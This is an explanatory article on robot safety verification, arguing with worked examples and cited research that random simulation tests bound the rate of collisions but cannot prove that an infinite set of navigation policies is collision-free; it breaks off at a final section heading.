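# Why random sampling cannot show that an infinite set of robot navigation policies is collision-free

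## What it means for an infinite set of policies to be collision-free

A robot navigation policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes, or its current state, to its next control action. Warehouse carts, drones and driverless cars apply such a rule many times a second. Designers often need assurance about a whole set of policies, because a manufacturer may let the customer choose the braking strength, or a learning algorithm may keep changing the policy after delivery. If a setting can take any value in a range, the set is infinite and nobody can test every policy in it. Designers usually draw policies at random instead, run them in simulation and count the collisions. A long run of tests without a collision supports a claim about how common collisions are, but not the claim that there are none, however many tests are run.

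### Two robots and a braking rule

Engineers often model a small wheeled robot as a "unicycle", whose state is a position and a heading and whose action is a forward speed and a turning rate. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) uses this model for robots that share an arena about two metres long and have to stay 15 centimetres apart. Suppose two such robots, A and B, drive straight at each other at 10 centimetres per second. When they are 40 centimetres apart, each brakes at a constant rate until it stops. The policies differ only in how hard the robot brakes, and the policy set is the range of braking strengths that the designer allows. At this speed, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within half a centimetre, while one that brakes at 0.04 metres per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres.

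A joint policy is one policy for each robot in the shared space, here a pair of braking settings. If A needs $s_A$ centimetres to stop and B needs $s_B$, the gap shrinks from 40 to $40 - s_A - s_B$. The robots touch when the gap is 15 centimetres, so they collide if $s_A + s_B$ is 25 or more. A robot that needs 20 centimetres is safe opposite one that needs 3 and unsafe opposite one that needs 6. The designer therefore has to check pairs of policies, which form the product set $\Pi_A \times \Pi_B$ of every policy for A combined with every policy for B.

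Published definitions of a policy differ in what goes into the rule. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, let the action depend on the current state, and also admit a fixed sequence of actions. For a robot in an unmapped building, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, let it depend on everything the robot has perceived so far. The claim of safety for two robots has the same shape either way:

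$$\forall (\pi_A, \pi_B) \in \Pi_A \times \Pi_B,\quad \forall x_0 \in X_0,\quad \forall t \ge 0:\quad \lVert p_A(t) - p_B(t) \rVert > d_{\min}$$

A policy set is collision-free if, for every joint policy, from every permitted starting state $x_0$, at every time $t$, the distance between the positions $p_A$ and $p_B$ exceeds the minimum $d_{\min}$. With more robots, the product has more factors, and the inequality must hold for every pair of robots.

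The set $X_0$ of permitted starting states must exclude every state from which no future action can avert a crash, because otherwise no set of policies would be collision-free. Janson and colleagues call such a state an "inevitable collision state". For example, two robots that start 15.5 centimetres apart at full speed will touch even if both brake as hard as they can.

If sensors are noisy or the surroundings are unknown, the formula needs another "for all". Janson and colleagues call a policy safe only if its next action avoids collision in every environment consistent with what the robot has seen. A policy that acts partly at random is safe only if its collision probability is zero. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, allow a small collision probability but require the limit to hold under every sequence of observations,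 because a looser definition would admit policies that technically meet the limit but behave badly.

None of this makes the robots useful. A and B can stand face to face forever and satisfy the formula perfectly.

### The order of the quantifiers

Every quantifier in the formula is a "for all", so adjacent ones can be swapped without changing the meaning. Replacing a "for all" with "there exists" weakens the claim. "For every policy of A there exists a policy of B that avoids a collision" is true even if A needs 24 centimetres to stop, provided that B may stop in half a centimetre, because B only needs to have some policy that accommodates A's. "For every starting state there exists a safe joint policy" gives even less assurance, since it leaves open who will choose that joint policy.

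In an infinite set, every joint policy can have a positive safety margin even though no single positive margin holds for all of them. Suppose the designer allows every stopping distance below 12.5 centimetres, but not 12.5 itself. Every pair of robots then keeps some margin beyond the required 15 centimetres, but that margin can be arbitrarily small when both robots need just under 12.5 centimetres to stop. This cannot happen in a finite set, because the smallest of finitely many positive margins is still positive. A designer who wants a safety margin for the whole infinite set therefore has to choose one margin first, then prove that every joint policy keeps it.

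### One counterexample against any number of passes

Negating the formula turns each "for all" into "there exists", so the claim is false if some joint policy, run from some permitted starting state, brings the robots too close at some moment. One such case is enough, and anyone can replay it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines a safety property as the requirement that a certain bad event never occurs, which a concrete counterexample can refute.

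By contrast, passed tests alone cannot prove that the set is collision-free. After $N$ clean runs, infinitely many joint policies remain untried. There is always another possible policy set that behaves identically in all $N$ runs but crashes in an untested case, so the results alone are not enough to distinguish the two sets. Simulations also stop (those of Akella and colleagues last 30 seconds), while the formula covers all time.

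Knowledge of how the policies work can settle whether an infinite set of them is collision-free. If every permitted stopping distance is below 12.5 centimetres, any two add up to less than 25 centimetres, and this holds for infinitely many pairs. A finite set of tests can also be enough if the designer knows how fast the smallest gap can change from one setting to the next, and tests a grid of settings fine enough, with large enough gaps, to rule out collisions between the grid points. The tests cannot supply the limit on the rate of change, so it has to come from analysis of the robots.

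### The zero-failure bound

Clean tests do establish something, and it is possible to say exactly what. Let $p$ be the unsafe fraction: the probability that a joint policy drawn at random from the set, under a stated distribution, causes a collision. (If the starting state matters, each test draws one of those too.) A single test passes with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent tests all pass with probability

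$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If $p$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, this probability would be below $\delta$. So a tester who sees $N$ clean results can state, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/N$. A thousand tests without a collision put the unsafe fraction below 0.3 percent, or about one joint policy in 333. A million put it below 0.0003 percent, or about one in 333,000. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

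The 95 percent describes the testing procedure. If the unsafe fraction were above the bound, at most one test campaign in twenty would find no collisions. The bound also depends on the inequality used. Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose one, for the same situation. After a thousand collision-free tests, it gives a bound of about 4.3 percent, which is about fourteen times looser.

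Akella and colleagues tried a bound of this kind on three simulated robots. Each test drew the robots' starting positions and goals at random. Since each choice of goals gives a different controller, the tests sampled from a continuous set of policies as well as a continuous set of starting states. The researchers wanted a guarantee covering at least 97.25 percent of cases, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. This takes 496 tests, and they ran 500. The required number of tests does not depend on the number of robots, because the formula does not include the dimension of the problem. They repeated the exercise with six robots and again used 500 tests per batch.

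In the reported first batch, all 500 runs passed, meaning that the robots kept their distance and reached their goals. The batch was then repeated fifty times, and the bound held every time, as it should have. But the worst score over those repeats was −2.26, and any score below zero is a failure, so a system that had passed 500 random tests could still fail. The failure was not a collision, because the separation part of the score cannot fall below −0.15. A score as low as −2.26 can only come from a robot far from its goal.

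### Why the bound falls short of the claim

Ray and Thakkar distinguish verification from reliability estimation for software in general. Verification means determining whether the set of failing inputs is empty, while reliability estimation means estimating the probability of that set. The zero-failure bound is a tool for reliability estimation, and using it for verification can go wrong in three separate ways.

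The unsafe fraction may be small but positive. Suppose the gentlest permitted braking stops a robot in 12.6 centimetres, which is one millimetre too far, and the two robots' stopping distances are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 12.6 centimetres. The colliding pairs form a small triangle in one corner of the square of all possible pairs, about one pair in 7,300. A thousand random tests have an 87 percent chance of finding no collision. The tester then correctly reports an unsafe fraction below 0.3 percent, but the set is not collision-free. A million encounters between robots with settings drawn the same way would produce about 137 collisions on average.

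The unsafe fraction may also be exactly zero even though a collision exists. If the gentlest setting is moved to 12.5 centimetres, the only pair that collides is the one in which both robots use that setting. This pair is a single point in the range of possible pairs, so it has no area. A billion random draws from the continuous range will not hit it, although a customer can produce the collision by turning both dials to the end stop. When the smallest gap varies smoothly with the settings and a collision means that the robots overlap rather than just touch, pairs close to a colliding pair also collide. Random sampling then has a positive probability of finding a collision, at least if the distribution covers the whole set. A collision can have zero probability when the robots only just touch, as here, or when policies switch abruptly from one behaviour to another.

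The unsafe fraction also depends on the test distribution, which deployment need not follow. Even sampling "evenly" requires choosing which quantity to sample evenly. If the range still ends at 12.6 centimetres but braking strength is drawn evenly instead of stopping distance, the policies and collisions stay the same. Gentle settings, however, take up a much smaller share of the range, so the unsafe fraction drops from one in 7,300 to about one in 4.5 million. We can't know whether either figure is right for deployment without knowing how customers will set the dial, and they may well favour gentle braking.

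Vincent and colleagues work out what a mismatch costs. Their guarantee assumes independent runs and a simulator that matches reality exactly, and they concede that neither assumption ever holds exactly in practice. If the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one by up to some amount $\alpha$, the corrected bound after a clean run of tests is the old bound plus $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at one percentage point, a thousand clean tests give 1.3 percent and a million give 1.0003 percent. Almost everything that the extra 999,000 runs bought is gone. (Estimating $\alpha$ is its own problem, and they suggest past experience or a comparison with real-world runs.)

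The number of runs required is also a practical obstacle. Similarly, the standard argument against validating driverless cars by driving them is that it would take too many miles.

### Sampling policies, sampling situations, and planners that sample

Much of the statistical literature on robot safety randomly samples situations rather than policies. Vincent and colleagues fix one policy and sample starting states, friction and the noise in the robot's motion. With no failures in $n$ runs, their bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, the exact form of the bound above. It applies only to the policy they tested, so a neighbouring policy in the same set needs its own tests.

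Testing many policies one by one also makes the bound on the selected policy less reliable. Vincent and colleagues imagine a hundred identical policies, each with its own fresh batch of runs and its own bound. A designer who picks the policy with the lowest bound is picking the luckiest batch. If each bound holds with probability 95 percent, the chosen one holds with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Raising that to 95 percent requires an error rate of about 0.05 percent for each bound instead of 5 percent. The permitted error rate falls towards zero as the number of policies grows, so this correction fails for an infinite set, although uniform convergence theorems can replace it for some infinite families of limited complexity.

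Akella and colleagues sample policies and situations together, which avoids having to count the policies. However, the resulting bound covers the mixture as a whole, not any particular policy in it. If a joint policy is a single point in a continuous set, it can crash from every permitted starting state without adding to the unsafe fraction.

Sampling-based motion planners also use random points, but for a different purpose. The best known, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random point in the space, extends the nearest branch of a growing tree towards it, keeps the extension if it hits nothing, and repeats until a branch reaches the goal. The planner only has to show that a path exists, so finding one is enough, even if the points were random and most of the space went unvisited. Corso and colleagues describe the same algorithm used for falsification, the directed search for a counterexample,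 where finding one is also enough.

Axelrod and colleagues build a version of the random-tree planner that returns only paths whose collision probability is provably below a chosen limit, and one of their example paths is certified at below 0.26 percent. The random tree finds the path, and the planner certifies it geometrically by checking that it stays out of a region around each uncertain obstacle that very probably contains the obstacle. The computation needed for the certificate grows with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted probability, while the number of random trials needed to estimate so small a probability grows with $1/\epsilon$.

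## Two robots at a crossing, where a collision always exists but is almost never drawn

In the braking example, a designer could remove every collision by forbidding the gentlest settings. That fix does not work for some policy sets. If some joint policies send robot A through a shared space first, others send robot B first, and a continuous range of settings connects them, then at least one setting in that range makes the robots collide. An invented crossing, whose numbers all follow from its geometry, shows how rare that collision can be.

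### The crossing

A and B are discs with a radius of 0.25 metres. A drives east and B drives north, on straight tracks that cross at right angles. Each starts 10 metres before the crossing point, waits for a time that its policy sets, and then drives at a constant 1 metre per second. Suppose A's centre reaches the crossing point at time $a$ and B's at time $b$. At time $t$, A is $t-a$ metres beyond the point and B is $t-b$ metres beyond it, where a negative number means that the robot has yet to arrive. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between their centres is

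$$(t-a)^2+(t-b)^2.$$

The squared distance between the centres is smallest halfway between the two arrivals, at $t=(a+b)/2$, where it equals $(a-b)^2/2$, so the smallest distance is $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$ metres. The discs overlap when their centres are less than 0.5 metres apart, so the robots collide exactly when their arrival times differ by less than $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ seconds.

A fleet controller sends both robots the same setting $\theta$, a number between −1 and 1, which determines the gap $b-a$ between the arrivals:

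$$g(\theta)=5\tanh(k\theta)\ \text{seconds}.$$

The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero in the middle. The constant $k$, which is positive, sets how steeply it rises. When the gap is positive, A sets off at once and B waits for that many seconds. When it is negative, A waits instead. Each value of $\theta$ is one joint policy, so the policy set is infinite. (Both robots need the same $\theta$. If each drew its own and $k$ were large, then in about half of all cases both would wait five seconds or neither would wait at all, and the first few tests would expose the problem.)

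The gap is negative at $\theta=-1$, positive at $\theta=1$ and continuous in between. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes a negative and a positive value on an interval also takes the value zero there. Some setting therefore makes both robots arrive at the same moment, whatever the value of $k$. Here that setting is $\theta=0$, and its neighbours collide too, as long as

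$$|5\tanh(k\theta)|<0.707,\quad\text{which means}\quad |\theta|<\frac{0.142}{k}.$$

If a tester draws $\theta$ uniformly from the range −1 to 1, the unsafe fraction is about $0.142/k$ for any $k$ above 0.142. A steeper curve narrows the range of colliding settings but never eliminates it.

| Steepness $k$ | Unsafe fraction | Chance that a million tests all pass | Tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a collision |
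|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 percent | practically zero | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 in 10,000 | practically zero | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 1.42 in 10 million | 87 percent | 21 million |
| 1 billion | 1.42 in 10 billion | 99.99 percent | 21 billion |

When $k$ is one million, the unsafe fraction is about 21 times smaller than the zero-failure bound after a million collision-free tests. The colliding settings lie around zero, which may well be a dial's default.

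A directed search finds the collision in far fewer runs than random sampling. The tester runs both ends of the range, sees A go first at one end and B at the other, and then tries the midpoint. If that run has no collision, the tester keeps the half that still has A first at one end and B first at the other, and repeats. The colliding band always lies inside the remaining interval, so the search must hit it before the interval becomes narrower than the band. With $k$ at a million, this takes at most 23 midpoints, even if the changeover is away from the centre of the range. The search needs fewer runs because the tester records which robot went first, not just whether they collided.

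### Sets that contain both orders

The same argument applies to any connected set of joint policies, not just the tanh curve. Connected roughly means that the set forms a single piece, as it does when a continuous path of permitted settings joins any two of its members. The gap is a continuous function of the joint policy, so its values over a connected set form an unbroken interval. If the set contains both "A first" and "B first", that interval includes negative and positive values, so it includes zero, and the set contains a collision.

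The argument holds only if the gap varies continuously with the policy, from a fixed starting state. Both robots must also get through the crossing under every joint policy. If they may stop for good, the designer can get from "A first" to "B first" without a collision by changing the settings until B halts short of the crossing, then until A halts as well, and then until B goes through. The robots must also stay on the ground, because a drone could change the order by flying over the other robot.

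The robots need not move at constant speed. Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013), in *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints*, let robots on fixed tracks vary their speed, provided that they never reverse. If A's position along its track is plotted on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, an encounter is a curve from the lower left to the upper right. The positions where the robots collide form a region in the middle, which in the crossing above is a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres. The curve passes below the disc if A goes first and above it if B does. For any number of robots, Gregoire and colleagues prove that one such curve can be continuously deformed into another without collisions if and only if every pair of robots whose tracks conflict goes through in the same order in both.

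The faster the gap changes with $\theta$, the rarer the collision can be. If the gap changes by at most $L$ seconds per unit of $\theta$, moving it from −0.707 to 0.707 seconds takes at least $1.414/L$ units. A uniform draw from a range of length 2 then lands in the colliding band with probability at least $0.707/L$. For the tanh curve, $L$ is $5k$, which gives $0.141/k$, almost the exact value. Smoothness, which engineers usually like in a controller, therefore guarantees a minimum unsafe fraction.

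*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves a related result for learned policies that turn random noise into robot actions. If such a policy responds smoothly to the noise and covers two separate safe manoeuvres, it must also have some probability of producing the unsafe actions in between. This probability grows as the response becomes smoother. The designer can accept these unsafe actions or reduce them by giving up one of the manoeuvres.

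### Splitting the set with a priority rule

The designer can prevent collisions at the crossing by permitting only gaps of at least one second, in either direction. The permitted settings then form two separate pieces, "A first" and "B first", with no continuous path between them, so the connectedness argument no longer applies. The centres stay at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, metres apart, which leaves at least 21 centimetres between the discs. A fixed priority rule gives up one of the orders and keeps only one piece, such as the one in which A always goes first. Traffic laws split the policies of larger fleets in a similar way. The formula for the closest distance covers every remaining joint policy, so no tests are needed.

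Real robots cannot stop instantly, so they need a rule for when to brake. In the scheme of Gregoire and colleagues, a planner decides in advance which robot of each conflicting pair goes first. At every time step, a robot that has to give way calculates a worst case in which it accelerates fully for one step and then brakes as hard as it can, while the robots with priority brake hard from the start. If this would break the assigned order, the robot must brake fully now. Otherwise, it may accelerate.

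The safety proof covers any acceleration at or below the rule's limit. A robot may therefore slow down for a pedestrian at any moment, and the infinitely many controllers that stay within the limit need no separate analysis. The proof assumes that the robots start in a state from which full braking keeps them safe, and that their braking strength exactly matches the model. For all the robots to cross, they must also accelerate when the rule allows it, and the priorities must not form a loop such as A before B, B before C and C before A. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) treats infeasible priorities more generally and finds that robots that respect them inevitably deadlock.

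A designer who wants to keep both orders can make the policy jump between them. For example, the gap could be 5 seconds when $\theta$ is zero or more and −5 seconds otherwise. In theory, no setting causes a collision. But if $\theta$ is a measurement, such as the difference between the two robots' distances from the crossing, A might read a tiny positive number and B a tiny negative one. Neither would then wait, and they would collide. A single shared reading would prevent this disagreement, but some device would still have to determine the sign of $\theta$ before the robots arrive.

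### The time a forced choice takes

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can guarantee to make a discrete choice from a continuously varying input within a time limit set in advance. The name comes from the story of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

His main example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then either crosses or waits for the train. A driver who arrives early enough is across before the train comes, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing is still on the near side. If the car's position at the moment the train reaches the crossing depends continuously on when the driver arrived, then some arrival time puts the car in the middle of the track. Since the track has width, a range of arrival times leads to a collision. This is the argument from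 the robot crossing, with arrival time in place of $\theta$.

Lamport argues that a driver can't avoid the problem by waiting whenever he is unsure, because he must then decide whether he is unsure, which is again a discrete choice from a continuous input. Random disturbances don't remove the problem either. They make it hard to put a driver into the undecided state on purpose, but they can push him into it as easily as out of it. A crossing gate reduces the risk without eliminating it, because a driver who hesitates while the gate comes down may get stuck under it.

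More time does help. In a well-designed electronic circuit, the probability of being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. Suppose the two robots use a mechanism that starts with the imbalance $\theta$ and doubles it every tenth of a second, and the tanh formula sets the gap from the amplified value. After two seconds the value has doubled 20 times, which makes $k$ about a million. A third second raises $k$ to about a billion and cuts the unsafe fraction to roughly one in 7.5 billion, so few engineers would worry about the collision, although it still exists.

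Computer designers make the same trade-off. A processor has to check whether an outside device has signalled for attention, and the signal may arrive during the check. Lamport thinks that some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem. Modern computers allow enough time for the decision that other kinds of failure are much more likely. He considers it an open question whether such indecision has caused accidents at railway crossings, partly because investigators would not think to look for it. He also concedes that no experiment of finite precision can prove or disprove the continuity that the principle depends on.

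A vehicle that may stop can avoid the collision, but it may be delayed. Lamport imagines a car that must pass a tree in the middle of the road on one side or the other. If the car's speed depends continuously on how close it would come to the tree, the car can always stop in time, but there is a very small probability that it will stand there for arbitrarily long. Deciding in advance, for example always to pass on the right, also removes this delay. Lamport considers this impractical for drivers, since nobody will wait at a crossing for a train that is an hour away. A robot fleet can probably tolerate such waits more easily, and a planner that assigns priorities well before the robots meet has more time to choose.

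Some collisions remain even in three dimensions, where the choice is no longer just left or right. Lamport considers an aeroplane that flies towards a stationary balloon and cannot stop. The pilot can climb or dive as well as turn, so there is a continuous range of ways past. Suppose that aeroplanes starting far to the east pass east of the balloon, those starting far above pass above it, and those starting far to the west or below do likewise. The starting positions along a large rectangle then lead to a closed loop of flight paths around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the loop must shrink with it, so at some stage it touches the balloon. A path of settings from "pass east" to "pass west" could avoid the balloon by going over the top, but a filled rectangle of starting positions must include one that leads to a collision.

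### Continuous policies around an obstacle

Control theory has a version of this result. In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag describes a dog that has to reach a motionless cat on the far side of an obstacle. Any rule that tells the dog which way to move from each position, and brings it safely to the cat from everywhere, must change abruptly at some point. This follows from John Milnor's theorem that the region from which a smooth rule leads to a stable target has the same overall shape as open space without holes. The plane around an obstacle has a hole, so a smooth rule must fail from some starting position, either because the dog hits the obstacle or because it never reaches the cat.

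The same difficulty can arise without an obstacle. The unicycle model of a wheeled robot cannot move sideways, and Sontag shows that no continuous rule based only on its state can park it stably at a given position and heading. He adds that a rule that also depends on time can often overcome this kind of difficulty.

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in policies that vehicles learn by trial and error. Standard methods use neural networks that produce continuous policies. The researchers compared two such methods with their own, MUPO, in which the network proposes several actions and the vehicle carries out the one with the highest weight. A small change in position can therefore switch the vehicle from one action to another. In one simulated task, the vehicle had to steer round a stationary obstacle. In the other,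 which closely resembles the crossing of A and B, it had to pass or yield to a vehicle coming from the left at constant speed.

In evaluations from a limited number of random starting positions, MUPO and one of the continuous methods both appeared to satisfy the safety constraints. Zou and colleagues then started the vehicle on the centre line and one centimetre to either side of it. Near the centre, the continuous policy blended "steer left" and "steer right" into "go straight on", towards the obstacle. The failing starts lay within a band on a sub-centimetre scale, and the researchers suggest that this is why the problem went unnoticed in earlier studies. They also tested the policies on a real warehouse robot driving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. The robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried with MUPO, but hit it from a central start with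 the continuous policy, which succeeded only from starts to the sides.

The paper's theorem is narrower than its claim that continuous policies "inevitably" violate the constraints. It rules out a safe continuous policy if the permitted starting states surround the obstacle and the goal region does not. When all starts lie on one stretch of road, a continuous policy can be safe by always passing on the same side, though this makes the detour longer for some starts. The paper illustrates such a policy. In this case, a collision is inevitable only for continuous policies that go left from starts on the left and right from starts on the right. The evidence for MUPO is also only a finite set of runs.

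Abrupt switches can also cause problems. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compares a learned policy with a simple rule that at every step picks whichever option looks most direct. In one case the robot travelled almost the same distance under both, but the rule took 143 steps and changed its option 55 times, while the learned policy took 98 steps and changed 10 times. In another case the rule steered the robot into an obstacle. A likely cause is that the options shift as the robot moves, and the rule does not store its last choice. The two controllers in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) do store theirs. Four obstacles, each passed on the left or right, give 16 combinations, and at each step both controllers compare the previous combination with one alternative.

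A robot that only has to avoid collisions, with no destination to reach, does not face the forced choice. Farber, Kurz and Pillin (2026), in *Autonomous Motion in Changing Environment, Fibrations and Reaction Mechanisms*, study two vehicles, each with a circular safety zone of radius 1. One may move in any way. The other, the robot, sets its velocity based on both positions and the first vehicle's current velocity. If the robot copies that velocity exactly, the distance between them stays constant. If it also adds a component directly away from the other vehicle, the distance grows exponentially. Both rules are continuous and prevent every collision, assuming the robot has perfect sensors without delay and can match any speed. Neither rule takes the robot to a chosen destination.

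Farber and colleagues examine the rules that multiply the other vehicle's velocity by a constant factor and turn it through a constant angle. Exact copying is the only safe rule in this infinite family, because the other vehicle can force a collision with a robot that follows any different rule. Suppose the factor is one half and the centres start 6 units apart. If the other vehicle drives 8 units towards the robot, the robot retreats 4 units. The centres are then 2 units apart, so the safety zones touch, and they overlap if the vehicle keeps going.

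When the robot does have a destination, Farber and colleagues measure the difficulty of planning by the smallest number of continuous pieces needed to build a planner. That number is two for one point-sized robot and one obstacle in the plane, and the formula they quote gives five for two robots and two obstacles. Knowing the obstacles' motion in advance does not lower the number. The planned route may jump wherever the planner switches from one piece to another.

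### Keep left and keep right

Splitting a policy set is safe only if robots from different pieces never meet. Suppose robots with the same 0.25-metre radius meet head-on in a corridor. Each policy moves its robot to the robot's left or right of the centre line by a fixed distance between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. Two keep-right robots move to opposite sides of the corridor because they face in opposite directions. Their centres pass at least 0.6 metres apart, leaving at least 10 centimetres between the discs. Two keep-left robots are just as safe. But when a keep-left robot meets a keep-right robot, both move to the same side of the corridor. They always collide because their centres are at most 0.2 metres apart sideways.

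There are infinitely many policies of each kind, and no continuous path leads from one kind to the other, so the connectedness argument does not apply to this set. The collisions come from mixing two conventions that are each safe on their own.

Now suppose that one policy in 10,000 keeps left. A tester may well run each policy against a copy of itself, since robots in one fleet often share the same software. Every such test passes, and would pass even if the tester could somehow try all the infinitely many policies. In the product set, these tests cover only the diagonal, where both robots have the same policy, and none of the collisions lie there. For two robots with independently drawn policies, the probability of a collision is

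$$2\times 0.0001\times 0.9999\approx 0.0002,$$

or about 2 in 10,000. Over a million encounters, this gives about 200 expected collisions. Yet after a million clean tests against copies, the zero-failure bound would be about 67 times lower than the rate in mixed traffic, since it holds only for encounters between copies.

The tester can fix this by drawing the two policies independently. About 15,000 tests then give a 95 percent chance of at least one collision. A keep-left robot collides in 9,999 out of 10,000 encounters, while a keep-right robot collides in only one.

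Lamport describes a similar meeting between two people, Alice and Bob, who walk towards each other and must decide as they meet which side to take. They will stop before they collide, but they could take arbitrarily long to get past each other. The corridor robots lose no time because their policies fix the side in advance, but this is safe only if they all use the same side. A tester who knows that both conventions are in use can find the collision in one test by pairing one robot of each kind.

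## The roundabout rule for vehicles, and what a sampled certificate establishes

The corridor robots were safe as long as they all kept to the same side. In 2005, Lucia Pallottino, Antonio Bicchi, Emilio Frazzoli and colleagues introduced the generalized roundabout policy, which applies a similar convention to vehicles that can't stop, such as aircraft cruising at one altitude. They proved that vehicles following the rule never collide, however many there are. They could not prove that every vehicle reaches its destination, so they ran tens of thousands of random simulations and issued a probabilistic certificate instead.

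### A vehicle that cannot stop, inside a disc that can

In *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues consider vehicles that move on an open plane at a constant speed of 1 with a minimum turning radius of 1. Each vehicle's destination is a position and a heading. Two vehicles collide if they come closer than a safety distance $d_s$. A vehicle knows the positions and headings of all others within $4+d_s$ of it, but not their destinations.

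If a vehicle turns right as sharply as it can, it drives round a circle with a fixed centre. The policy reserves a disc around this centre for the vehicle, with radius $R = 1+d_s/2$. The vehicle is always 1 unit from the centre, leaving a margin of $d_s/2$ to the edge of the disc. Let $\omega$ be the turning rate, from −1 for the sharpest right turn to 1 for the sharpest left turn. The disc moves in the vehicle's heading direction at speed $1+\omega$, so at $\omega=-1$ it stands still while the vehicle circles inside it. To send the disc in a new direction, the vehicle keeps circling until it faces that way and then turns less sharply.

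The policy steers the disc and lets the vehicle follow. If the path is clear, the vehicle circles until it faces its goal, drives straight until the disc reaches its final position, and circles again until it reaches its own final position and heading. If another disc is in the way, the vehicle holds its own disc still until the vehicle's heading allows the disc to roll anticlockwise around the obstacle. If the other disc moves away in the meantime, the vehicle turns left as sharply as the rule permits, for at most one full turn, to regain contact.

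### The proof that vehicles never collide

The reserved discs must not overlap at the start, so their centres have to be at least $2R$ apart. Suppose the discs of vehicles $i$ and $j$, with centres $c_i$ and $c_j$, later touch. The rule then allows vehicle $i$ to move its disc only if

$$\dot c_i\cdot(c_i-c_j)\ge 0,$$

which means that the disc may slide past the other or move away from it, but not towards it. Vehicle $j$ obeys the mirror image of this constraint. The squared distance between the centres changes at the rate

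$$2\,\dot c_i\cdot(c_i-c_j)+2\,\dot c_j\cdot(c_j-c_i).$$

Neither term can be negative, so the distance does not shrink. A vehicle with no permitted direction can always stop its disc at once by turning sharply right. The absence of overlap is therefore an invariant, because it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. Each vehicle also stays at least $d_s/2$ from the edge of its own disc, so any two vehicles stay at least $d_s$ apart.

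The argument applies to one pair of discs at a time, so it works for any number of vehicles. Earlier proofs for related methods covered at most three or five aircraft. The argument also does not depend on the destinations, so it covers infinitely many combinations of them. A new vehicle may join at any time, provided that its disc fits between the others. Each vehicle has little to check, because at most six discs of equal size can touch a given one. Pallottino and colleagues also had to rule out infinitely many changes of mode within a finite time, because if these occurred, the equations would no longer determine how the vehicles move.

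The proof assumes that all vehicles follow the rule, have the same speed and turning circle, and know their neighbours' positions exactly. A single vehicle can break the invariant by turning left when it should hold its disc still.

### Why arrival needed sampling

Vehicles that never collide may still circle forever. This can happen with four vehicles whose destinations lie close together. One starts in the middle, and the discs of the other three surround its disc at equal distances. The outer three roll around the middle disc endlessly, the middle vehicle cannot move its disc in any direction, and none of the four reaches its destination. Engineers call this a livelock, because the vehicles keep moving without making progress.

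To exclude such cases, Pallottino and colleagues introduced a sparsity condition on the destinations. For every $m$ from 2 up to the number of vehicles, a circle of radius $\rho(m)$, wherever it lies, may contain the centres of at most $m-1$ destination discs, where

$$\rho(m)=\begin{cases}2R & \text{for } m\le 4,\\ \left(1+\cot(\pi/m)\right)R & \text{for } m\ge 4.\end{cases}$$

For $m=2$, this means the centres of any two destination discs are at least $4R$ apart, the minimum distance that leaves room for a third disc between them. With ten vehicles or fewer, this spacing implies the rest of the condition, because the larger circles can't hold enough points that far apart to violate it.

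For every set of destinations that violates the condition, Pallottino and colleagues construct a start that leads to a livelock, so no weaker condition on the destinations alone can guarantee arrival from every permitted start. They also prove that the condition is sufficient for two vehicles by checking the six combinations of modes the vehicles can be in when their discs touch. They conjecture that it is sufficient for more vehicles, but describe a proof as "overwhelmingly complex".

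Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues instead tested the conjecture by simulation in *Probabilistic verification of a decentralized policy for conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*. They drew starts and destinations for ten vehicles uniformly from an area of 800 by 700 units, with a safety distance of 18, and discarded draws that violated the conditions. The area was crowded enough that the last vehicle took on average 80 percent longer to arrive than it would have without collision avoidance. A run counted as a success if all ten vehicles arrived within 4,000 time units. Trial runs had suggested that raising the limit beyond 1,600 would change little.

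The researchers took the number of runs from the Chernoff bound. To estimate a probability to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, it requires

$$N>\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent runs. An accuracy of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence takes about 26,500. They ran 27,000, and all of them succeeded. Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues, in *Decentralized and scalable conflict resolution strategy for multi-agents systems*, then varied the number of vehicles from 2 to 10 and the safety radius from 2 to 18. They asked for an accuracy of 0.75 percent with 99.25 percent confidence, ran 50,000 simulations, and again saw no failures.

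### What the certificate asserts

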